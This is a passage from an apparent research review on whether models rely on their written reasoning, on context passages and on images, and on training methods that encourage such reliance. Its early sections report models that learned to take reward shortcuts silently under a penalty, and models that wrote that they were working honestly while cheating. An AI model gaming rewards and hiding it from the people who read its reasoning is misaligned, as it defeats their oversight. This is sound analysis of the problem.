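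Another test was a more reliable training target. It alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge used in one step of the reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test improved scores on the others in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. The average gains across all the tests were small, at most 0.02 on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues did not include tests with hints, so their results do not show whether a model that relies more on its written reasoning also leaves less out of it.

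### A penalty that led to omissions

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results.

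Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During the training run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% in its reasoning, yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If these figures all describe the same shortcuts, the number taken silently roughly quadrupled.

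For example, suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt that fails earns 0, and mentioning a shortcut loses half a point. In three attempts, the model takes a shortcut and says so (0.5 points), takes one without saying so (1 point), and tries honestly but fails (0 points). The average is 0.5, so training makes the unmentioned shortcut more probable and the honest failure less probable. The penalty discourages the model from mentioning shortcuts, but they still earn more than honest attempts that fail.

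Google then hid the reasoning from the scoring, and in a comparable run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. Both figures on silent shortcuts come from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

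The model's written reasoning left something out, but nothing in the figures suggests that the model had stopped using that reasoning. A truncation test, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the answer changes, might well have shown that its answers still depended on it.

Models can also learn to omit things from their reasoning without a penalty on particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to take shortcuts while writing that they were solving the task honestly. This happened when training included a KL penalty, a common addition that discourages a model from departing from what its original version would have written. The original version would probably have written little about cheating, so the penalty may have discouraged the model from mentioning the shortcuts more than from taking them.

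### Is unused reasoning harmless?

One could object that unused reasoning does no harm when a model can solve the task without it. If a model can rotate a grid of numbers correctly without writing out steps, a vague paragraph before the answer wastes only a little time. And when a task requires written steps, the model will have to use them.

A proof by He and colleagues supports that last point. It shows that, for certain problems that need many successive steps, no form of training can preserve a model's accuracy once someone replaces its reasoning with filler. The proof applies as the problems grow longer, and nobody knows where the limit lies for ordinary mathematics questions. But in the experiments, erasing the reasoning did lower the accuracy of open models on competition mathematics, by 52 to 82 percentage points.

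The objection is right about accuracy. But people also read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its answer, and reasoning the model didn't use doesn't help them do that. Suppose a model rejects an insurance claim because of the claimant's address but writes an unrelated argument about the policy's terms. A reader who checks the argument may find no mistakes, and correcting any they do find won't change the model's decision.

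Readers also can't easily tell when a model hasn't used its reasoning. Vague reasoning is a warning sign, but models can ignore detailed reasoning too. On most of Lobo and colleagues' question sets, GPT-4 typically wrote more than four steps, many of which had little influence on its answer. Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, so the problem may become more common as models improve.

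Even reasoning that a model needs may not show a reader how the model reached its answer. The proofs by He and colleagues do not require the text to be honest or readable. In their mathematics experiments, shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, but scrambling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning. The model needed the content of the sentences to give its answer, but not their logical order.

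## When should a model set its evidence aside?

Researchers usually create a knowledge conflict by writing a false passage. When the prompt names London as the capital of Poland, a model that answers London gets a high score for evidence reliance. The tests may therefore be rewarding gullibility, since the same model might accept a false web page just as readily.

This objection has little force when the question is about the evidence itself, such as which point on a plot is lowest or what a paper reports, because the answer depends only on the plot or paper. The objection matters for questions about the world, where the model's memory may be more reliable than the passage.

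### Weighing evidence by Bayes' rule

For questions about the world, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a passage should change an answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if one answer is right than if the other is. Suppose a model gives odds of 99 to 1 that the capital of France is Paris rather than Lyon, and then reads a passage that names Lyon. If such a passage is ten times more likely when Lyon is right, the odds become 99 to 10, and the probability of Paris is still about 91%. If it is a thousand times more likely, the odds become 99 to 1,000, and the probability of Lyon is about 91%. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, even if the two passages have the same wording.

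The ratio depends on what mistakes a source makes as well as how often it makes them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a formula for a source that is right with probability r:

likelihood ratio = r / ((1 − r) × m)

Here m is the share of the source's mistakes that name this wrong answer. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time names Lyon. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 100 cities, the ratio is 900. If all its mistakes about France name Lyon, the ratio is only 9. A claim that matches a common misconception is therefore weak evidence, even from a fairly reliable source.

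By this standard, a model makes a mistake when the weight it gives a source doesn't match the source's reliability, whether it dismisses a trustworthy page or accepts a doubtful one. Most tests of knowledge conflict can't detect either mistake, because they give the model a passage with no author or track record, so nobody can tell how much weight it deserved.

An instruction can also change which answer is right. If the user tells the model to answer only from the passage, the right answer is Lyon, however sure the model is of Paris. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 questions, each with a document consisting of one false sentence. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed the document essentially every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain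 errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

### Skepticism after instruction tuning

Some of the resistance that instruction tuning produces may be good judgment. Pandere and colleagues presented the same false facts with and without supporting detail. For example, one prompt stated only that Lionel Messi plays basketball, while the other added that he was a professional drafted into the NBA and celebrated for his play. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

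| Model family | Bare sentence, pretrained | Bare sentence, instruction-tuned | Coherent passage, pretrained | Coherent passage, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Only Qwen became noticeably more resistant to the coherent passages. The passages' invented details were enough to overcome the models' skepticism, even without independent support.

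The prompts may exaggerate the contrast. Each bare-sentence prompt gave the sentence, then repeated it up to the missing answer. Pretrained models are good at continuing repeated text, so some of their false answers may be copying. The coherent passages stated the false answer three to five times, which also encourages copying. The researchers did not use a chat template, so the instruction-tuned models were not prompted in their usual format.

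These results suggest that the instruction-following version of Ministral-3 may have improved on its pretrained version when it gave more memorized capitals, because it was rejecting a bare false statement. But skepticism doesn't justify the decline that Goyal and colleagues found during instruction tuning, which also occurred when the prompt told the model to answer only from the text. It also doesn't justify giving the same answer about a scientific paper after the paper's key facts have changed.

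A coherent passage can be less persuasive than a single sentence. In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two large instruction-tuned models to choose between a false answer in the text and the answer they had given from memory. On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B chose the false answer 55% of the time when a single sentence supported it, but only 30% when a paragraph of evidence and argument did. Qwen2.5-72B chose it 57% and 36% of the time. Llama also accepted false answers much more often when they were the same kind of thing as the true answer (65%) than when they were not (20%). A model following Bayes' rule would show the same tendency, because an answer of the wrong kind is less plausible to begin with.

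### Too much weight on other people's answers

A more direct test is to tell the model how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave models four-option questions with an answer suggested by a predictor of known accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, its suggestion should multiply the odds on that option by 3r/(1 − r). The multiplier is 57 for a predictor that is right 95% of the time, 1 at 25%, and 0.16 at 5%. A suggestion from a predictor that is right less than 25% of the time should therefore count against the option it names.

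Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds on the suggested answer by about 360. On average, it multiplied them by only about 4.3 in a small Qwen model and 1.5 in a small Gemma model. Both models even moved toward answers suggested by a predictor described as never right and by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They could treat a hint as evidence against an option, since they moved away from one when a professor said it was wrong, but they took little account of the stated accuracy.

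Training that rewards a model for following suggestions might produce this behavior. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on an artificial task, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though it still followed the informative source more strongly. This is one possible drawback of training models on false passages, which the next section covers. The experiment does not show how the Qwen and Gemma models came to behave this way, and larger models may be better at taking stated accuracy into account.

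Kawada and Kellis found a related problem in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer, and estimated how much of each model's initial preference survived:

log odds after = w × log odds before + weight of the proposal

Bayes' rule requires w = 1, but the models' values ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. If w were 0.4 in the Paris example, the initial odds of 99 to 1 would count as only about 6 to 1. The weaker passage, with its ratio of ten, would then raise the probability of Lyon to 61%. All nine models discounted their own preference more when the proposal came from a tool than from a user.

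The models often accepted proposed answers that they could tell were wrong. Twelve models first judged proposed answers to a set of logic problems in a separate check. When they then had to solve the problems, they adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected.

Even so, a wrong proposal could help a model that was less likely than its source to be right. On arithmetic problems the models almost never solved alone, a wrong answer close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems they usually solved, a similar proposal lowered accuracy from 76% to 22%. So whether a model should consult a source depends on both its own chance of being right and the source's.

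### When extra text does harm

Some text should have no effect on a model's answer. The sentence "Computers are useful" is equally likely whatever the capital of Germany is, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Yet in *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that putting it before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for Berlin by 1.1 on a logarithmic scale. If the other scores had stayed the same, this would have cut the odds on Berlin to a third. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3.

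In five pretrained models, the researchers traced part of the harm from irrelevant text to a small group of attention heads. When these heads attended to the irrelevant text, they contributed less support to the right answer. Stopping about ten heads per model from attending to that text recovered, on average, 57% of the accuracy lost to it on four other tasks. The models kept most of the benefit of relevant text, so distraction can be at least partly reduced without making a model ignore useful evidence.

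Losses can be much larger when an agent's tools keep returning bad results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept an agent's prompt and tools the same and changed only what the tools returned. The misleading search results were paragraphs on the wrong subject, and the calculator's misleading answers were typically off by about 10%.

| Task and model | Accurate results | No results | Misleading results |
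|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

An agent that recognized the misleading results as useless could have scored about as well as one given no results. GPT-4o instead failed almost every question it could have answered from memory. The scores do not distinguish cases where agents believed the bad results from cases where they kept searching and never answered, since both would count as failures.

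When the first search was misleading but later ones were accurate, Qwen's score on the multi-step questions recovered to 39.1. Warning the agents that results might be unreliable helped only modestly. Rejecting a bad result is useful only if the agent has a better answer to fall back on. A filter that rejected suspicious results helped Qwen but made a Llama model worse.

Training can also make an agent gather evidence it doesn't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, rewarding only the final answer. During training, Qwen2.5-7B's tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. There was no penalty for calls, so another call was worthwhile if it made a right answer even slightly more likely.

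The researchers then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 points for each tool call in a correct solution. Across three tests, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points. A 32B model also made far fewer calls, and its accuracy rose slightly. Most of the calls the models stopped making had therefore been unnecessary. An outcome reward can lead a model to rely on its tools too much or too little, depending on what produces right answers during training.

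### Do the three regimes reconcile these findings?

Jeripity Venkata proposes that studies of knowledge conflict disagree because they put models in three different situations. If a model sees a single document before it has stated an answer, the document's coherence matters most. If the model has already committed to an answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. If the prompt says which source to use, that instruction usually decides the answer.

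The large effect of instructions supports the last of these claims. The claim about commitment also has some support. When a false sentence came before the question, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it about 98% to 99% of the time. When Claude had already answered the question and the false sentence came in a later message, it followed the sentence for 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of well-known ones. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically. Under Bayes' rule, a model should resist more where it has better reason to be confident. However, the later message also said that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more resistant.

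The claim about coherence is the weakest. Jeripity Venkata inferred it by comparing earlier studies and did not vary coherence in the new experiments. There, a single unsupported sentence persuaded three commercial models almost every time, while the instruction-tuned models that Pandere and colleagues tested followed such sentences only 22% to 37% of the time. Both studies belong to the same regime, so the framework does not explain the gap. It also does not predict Wang and colleagues' finding that paragraphs were less persuasive than single sentences.

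Other differences between the studies may explain more. Without a document, the five models in the commercial test answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the questions involved no real conflict. In a chat, a user who puts a statement before a question may also seem to be asking the model to accept it. The model would then be following an apparent instruction rather than being fooled.

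### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs evidence whose reliability varies and is known, so that researchers can calculate how much each answer should change. Guo and colleagues stated the reliability as a percentage. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives the model the initial odds, each source's past record, and links showing which reports came from earlier ones, so researchers can calculate the exact odds the model should reach. A report that only repeats another should not change those odds, just as ten websites that copy one mistake should not count as ten pieces of evidence.

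The scoring should also penalize errors in both directions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a failed tool or conflicting records, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. As with minimal pairs, the agent must get both tasks right to pass, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

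The same design would work for knowledge conflicts. Suppose a model gives option A 10 times the probability of option B on a four-option question, and a source then recommends B. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds become 57 to 10 in favor of B, and the model should switch. If the source is right only 25% of the time, it is no better than chance, and the model should keep A. But web pages rarely come with a stated accuracy, so the test would also need versions in which the model must judge reliability from signs such as who wrote the page and whether independent sources agree.

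## What training makes a model depend on its evidence?

A model can ignore the evidence and still score well in training when it can answer most of the examples without it. Developers can discourage this in two ways. They can change the examples so that the model needs the evidence to answer correctly, or change the objective so that the model scores worse when its answer does not depend on the evidence. Goyal and colleagues took the first approach by removing the examples for which the context was least necessary.

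### Passages with swapped facts

That filter doesn't suit many instruction datasets, so Goyal and colleagues also tried counterfactual augmentation, which adds examples whose passages contradict the model's memory. In their simple model of attention, training on a passage that gives Bangkok as Thailand's capital moves attention away from the context, because memory already supplies the answer. If the passage and the sample answer both name Chiang Mai, memory supplies the wrong answer, so training on the example discourages relying on memory.

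The researchers added question-answering passages with swapped names, like those of Longpre and colleagues, to two instruction datasets. In Alpaca, where the additions equaled 10% of the original data, the trained model followed false biographies considerably more often, but it did no better when asked to give a familiar saying the wrong ending. In TULU, where the additions equaled only 1%, the improvement on biographies was minimal, and the model's reliance on the text still declined during training.

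The augmented Alpaca data also lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. The paper attributes this to the added examples discouraging factually correct answers, while SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. If so, the model may have learned partly to avoid whatever it remembered, since simply following the passage would still give the right answer on SQuAD. The quality of the added passages may also have mattered. The paper notes that software for swapping names often misses some mentions of the original, which leaves the text incoherent.

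Goyal and colleagues' other remedy is to train only the query and key weights in the attention layers. These weights control how much attention each token gets, while the value weights control what the token then contributes. Leaving the value weights unchanged should let the model shift its attention without memorizing more facts. The method increased reliance on passages about invented world events, but not on false biographies or altered sayings, and it could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

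### Plots that the model has to read

Ye and colleagues built training questions that a model can't answer without the accompanying plot but can sometimes answer with it. It has to succeed sometimes because it can't learn from a reward for correct answers if every attempt fails. Before training, they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question 16 times with its plot and 16 times without. The model was right only 0.3% of the time without the plot. On 93% of the questions, the plot helped and the 16 attempts with it included both right and wrong answers.

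The questions come from 720 computer-generated scenes, each drawn in two versions. In the pair described earlier, the lowest point moves, so its x-coordinate changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest, or the picture changes but the answer does not. Each version has two questions, one about the coordinate and one about the point's label, which makes 2,880 training prompts. The researchers used ordinary GRPO and left the reward for correctness and format unchanged. They scored the two versions of a scene separately, so the reward did not compare them.

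The training plots had 8 or 12 points. The table shows accuracy on new plots with 20.

| How the question identifies the point | Before training | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a relation, such as "the lowest point" | 42.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| By name | 62.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| By name, with an arrow marking it | 61.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |

The model improved on all three kinds of question, although it was trained on only the first kind and the questions about labels. The vision encoder stayed fixed, so the improvement came from the language part using the same visual information better. The model improved partly because it found the right point more often. On plots where the original model could not name the point that fit the description, accuracy at giving the coordinate rose from 14% to 63% after training.

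Two controls show that the model used the images and learned from them. When gray canvases replaced the test plots, accuracy on the relation questions fell to zero. When gray canvases replaced the training plots, the model gained almost nothing, even when tested with real plots. After 30 steps, the models trained on real plots were on average 35 percentage points ahead of those trained on gray canvases, with four runs of each. On Geometry3K, by contrast, training on gray canvases had produced between half and four fifths of the gain from training on real images.

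Training with the captions described earlier, which revealed the answers, cut the gain by nearly two thirds. With captions at test time as well, these models reached at most 65.5% accuracy, still below the models trained on plots alone.

Stopping training when the reward leveled off would have missed much of the improvement in accuracy on the more crowded plots. The reward passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on those plots kept rising until step 75.

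The model also improved on other coordinate plots. Its pair accuracy on the earlier named-point test, which the researchers had built before the training set, rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Scores for reading marked values and tables in other visual formats changed by at most 5.3 points, so the model had not become generally better at reading images.

Training only on constructed plots also made the model worse at ordinary image questions. The researchers varied the share of constructed questions in a 30-step run and filled the rest with questions from ViRL39K.

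| Share of constructed questions | Change on 20-point plots | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

A one-third share produced over 80% of the gain on plots. It kept the original accuracy on ordinary questions but missed most of the 3.9 points that ordinary training would have added. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

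### Preferring the right image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *MDPO* that a model can go through preference tuning without learning anything from the images. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a test for invented details.

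Their remedy adds comparisons in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. Let y be the preferred answer to question q, m the true image and m′ a worse one. The added loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log (p(y | q, m) / p₀(y | q, m)) − log (p(y | q, m′) / p₀(y | q, m′))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the frozen copy from before this stage, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is 0.1.

The loss falls only if training changes the answer's log-probability differently for the two images. Suppose training raises the log-probability by 5 with both images, perhaps because the model has learned to prefer that style of answer. The two terms cancel and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. If training instead raises the log-probability by 5 with the true image and lowers it by 5 with the worse one, the loss falls to 0.31.

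The model could also reduce this loss by making the preferred answer less probable with both images, as long as the probability fell further with the worse image. The researchers therefore added a third term, called an anchor, which pushes the probability of the preferred answer with the true image above its starting value.

The worse image was a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The crop resembles the original but contains too little information to support the answer. Crops worked better than unrelated images, which the researchers think were too easy to recognize as wrong.

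| Model and training | MMHalBench score (out of 6) | Responses with invented details |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, original | 2.11 | 58% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% |
| Bunny-3B, MDPO without the image comparison | 2.36 | 53% |
| Bunny-3B, MDPO | 2.96 | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 2.19 | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 2.39 | 54% |

Bunny improved most on questions that make a false claim about the picture, where its score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with MDPO. On questions about the attributes of objects, it scored lower with MDPO than before any preference tuning. The MDPO model may invent fewer details partly because it says less. On another benchmark, it mentioned 67% of the objects in the images, compared with 74% for the DPO model.

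### What later versions changed

Most later work has looked for better wrong images. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained with a single wrong image learns too narrow a distinction. A model that learns to reject a green apple may learn to reject green things but still fail to reject a pear. Their method compares the true image with three wrong ones that differ from it in different ways, such as object, color or layout. They describe two other methods, S-VCO and Re-Align, that replace the crop with counterfactual or retrieved images. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses counterfactual images designed to induce hallucinations.

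Li and colleagues also retested MDPO on a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using about 5,000 preference pairs with detailed human feedback. The share of MMHalBench responses with invented details fell from 51% to 37.5% with plain DPO, 49.8% with MDPO, and 32.3% with their own method. Across all their benchmarks, the average improvement over the original model was 21% for plain DPO, 0.2% for MDPO, and 30% for their method. These averages combine measures with very different scales, and the retest comes from researchers with a competing method. But the results suggest that comparing images adds less when the preference pairs already target invented details, or that cropped images are a poor choice for some models and data.

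The choice of examples may matter more than the exact loss. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses 4,000 pairs of charts that differ in a label, a number or the position of an element. With these pairs, standard preference tuning on answers and images, MDPO and S-VCO gave similar results, and each beat supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 ordinary examples. Like the plots from Ye and colleagues, each pair isolates a change that affects the answer, while a random crop may leave the relevant detail unchanged.

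Preference tuning can also strengthen one bias while weakening another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B conflicting information in text and in an image. The model favored whichever came second by almost 70 points in either order. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on 1,834 preference pairs, each built around an image of a passage that supported a false answer. After this training, the model followed misleading images less often overall, but it favored text even more strongly when the text came second.

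### Teaching a model to decline

Comparing two images can teach a model which one supports an answer, but not what to write when neither does. TIDE, a two-stage training method from Ahmed and colleagues, tries to teach both.

Their theory begins with the evidence advantage of an image v, which measures how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer compared with a blank image:

A(v) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank)

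For each question, the loss compares the right image v₀ with several wrong ones:

loss = −log [exp A(v₀) / Σ exp A(vₖ)]

The sum runs over all K images, including the right one. A model that ignores the image has the same advantage for each, so its loss is log K, or 1.61 for five images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if images carry any information about the answers, no model that ignores the images can minimize this loss plus the ordinary one.

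This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a model that ignores informative images can't minimize the ordinary loss either. The contrast only increases the penalty for ignoring them. By the same theorem, reading the image can lower the contrastive loss by at most I(A; V | Q), so the extra penalty is also small when most answers can be guessed from the question.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly on this contrast, and it learned the comparison. On a sample of training questions, the model found the answer most probable with the right image 94% of the time, up from 75%. Yet its mirage rate on blank and wrong images, as scored by the judge that reads only the reply, fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%.

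In the formula, the term for the blank image is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, and the loss does nothing to change the model's response to a blank image. For a wrong image, the loss makes one particular answer less probable but does not make declining more probable, so the model can give a different answer with the same confidence.

The recipe's first stage uses a different contrast. It matches the model's internal representation of a question with that of the right image, without using the answer. It trains only the projector, which passes the vision encoder's output to the language part. The theorem does not cover this version. Used alone, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%.

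In the second stage, the model sees each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one of another kind. It learns to answer when the image is right and decline otherwise. The table shows the average over four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input | Failure counted | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
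| Wrong image of another kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The recipe lowered the mirage rate in all 15 main training runs, which covered ten models. Rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. Models still had the most trouble with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, because they have to check the details of the picture to reject it.

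The main drawback is that the model also declines some questions it could have answered. Across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed, it refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid inputs. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. In the run that reached 2.9% mirages, InternVL3-8B refused 44% of valid inputs, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

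Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this reduced refusals from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

Almost all of the benefit comes from the second stage. In an earlier version of the experiment, the mirage rate was 9.7% after the second stage alone and 9.4% after both stages. The refusals also had to accompany bad images, since teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about the right image left the rate at 77%. Wrong images chosen at random worked as well as those chosen by kind.

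Learning to decline did not make the model better at reading images. Its score on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after. TIDE therefore addresses missing and mismatched images, while training on the constructed plots teaches a model to read the correct image.

### Rewarding dependence on the image

Reinforcement learning can include a similar comparison in its objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, first examined 200 wrong answers from a 3B model trained with ordinary GRPO, and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, takes each response the model writes and calculates its probability twice, once with the full image and once with about 60% of the image blacked out in random patches:

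r = p(response | question, full image) / p(response | question, masked image)

The training objective then becomes, in simplified form,

objective = usual GRPO objective + γ × divergence between the two distributions

The divergence is large when hiding most of the image greatly changes the probability of the response. Like the rewards for using search results or written reasoning, it measures dependence and not accuracy, so the model still needs the reward for correct answers. The researchers' estimate, r − log r − 1, also rises as r falls below 1, which happens when the response is less probable with the full image than with the masked one. This is the opposite of what they intended.

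Training with PAPO instead of GRPO raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 47.9% to 49.9% for the 3B model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7B model. About three fifths of the 7B gain came from one counting test, where the score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The 7B model's geometry score did not change.

The paper's headline range, a relative improvement of 4.4% to 17.5%, overstates the benefit of PAPO. The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with a 7B model whose training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had broken down. When the researchers stabilized that training, the comparison model scored 62.3%, against 63.2% for the model trained with PAPO.

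Fixing a misreading did not always fix the answer. The researchers followed up 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. With PAPO, 41% of the answers became correct, 24% still contained a misreading, and 25% contained another kind of error.

Giving the divergence too much weight ruined the model. With γ at 0.04, twice the best value, the 3B model's average fell to 34.4%. A 7B model that broke down in the same way filled its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. The probability of such text can change a lot when part of the image disappears, so the model raised the divergence without reading anything in the image. The researchers prevented most of these failures by also penalizing unpredictable text, but this did not help when γ was 0.04.

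MIRL, the method from Zhang and colleagues, limits this risk by capping the reward and applying it only to the part of the response that describes the image. The model first writes a description and then reasons from it. The reward for the description is the average, over its tokens, of

log p(token | image, question, earlier text) − log p(token | question, earlier text)

The researchers cap this at 0.5, so the score stops rising once the description's tokens are on average about 1.65 times as probable with the image as without it. They call the score mutual information. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) gives a derivation that explains the name. Averaged over images and texts, the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image equals the information the image provides about the next token.

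MIRL also uses the score to allocate computation. Out of ten responses, it keeps the six whose descriptions score highest and has the model write a second line of reasoning from each. The table shows how the rewards affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with this selection used throughout.

| Reward | Mathematics | Multi-step reasoning | General image questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
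| Correct answers only | 69.2% | 72.1% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| Image score only | 71.8% | 72.4% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Both | 73.4% | 74.4% | 63.5% | 70.2% |

Adding the image score improved the average but lowered accuracy on general image questions, where one might expect it to help most. Even the model trained on the image score alone averaged 14 points more than the original model's 54.8%, so much of the total gain may have come from learning to write in the required format, which the paper says the image score speeds up.

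Several methods refine PAPO. *CPPO* (2026) applies a contrastive loss only to the tokens that seem to describe what the model sees. A 7B model averaged 48.2% with CPPO and 46.8% with PAPO when trained on the same data for the same number of steps. *CFPO* (2026) adds another divergence between responses with intact and altered visual evidence, and also reports higher scores than PAPO. *VC-OPD* (2026) uses the comparison between intact and altered visual evidence in on-policy distillation.

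Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison when the model answers, by amplifying the difference between the model's word probabilities with and without the evidence. It does not train the model, and Goyal and colleagues describe its gains in instruction-tuned models as limited.

### Needs, costs and transfer

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Where the gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
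| Swapped-fact passages | Passages edited consistently | Lower accuracy on truthful passages | Similar biographies, but not altered sayings |
| Constructed plots | A program that draws scenes and calculates answers | Lower accuracy on ordinary questions, unless mixed with them | Other coordinate plots |
| MDPO | Preferred and rejected answers, plus cropped images | Fewer objects mentioned | Three benchmarks for invented details, but little gain in a later retest |
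| TIDE | Blank and wrong images | Refusals on valid images | New subjects and a separate benchmark |
| PAPO | A second probability calculation with a masked image | Slower training that can break down | Mainly counting, for the 7B model |
| MIRL | Responses that begin with a description | Lower accuracy on general image questions | Mathematics and multi-step reasoning |

Methods that change the objective are easier to apply to existing data. PAPO needs no new labels, but its extra calculation and related processing made each training step 19% longer for the 3B model and 42% longer for the 7B model. Constructed plots require no change to the training procedure, but someone has to write the program that draws them. Writing such a program is straightforward for coordinates and much harder for photographs.

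TIDE has the best evidence of transfer. When Ahmed and colleagues left each of their ten subject areas out of the second-stage training in turn, the mirage rate on the missing area averaged 9.0%, close to the 8.5% they measured after training on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, both stages together lowered the rate from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. These tests still used blank and mismatched images, so they do not show how the model would respond to other bad inputs. The model did refuse more often as valid images became blurrier, although its training included no blurred images.

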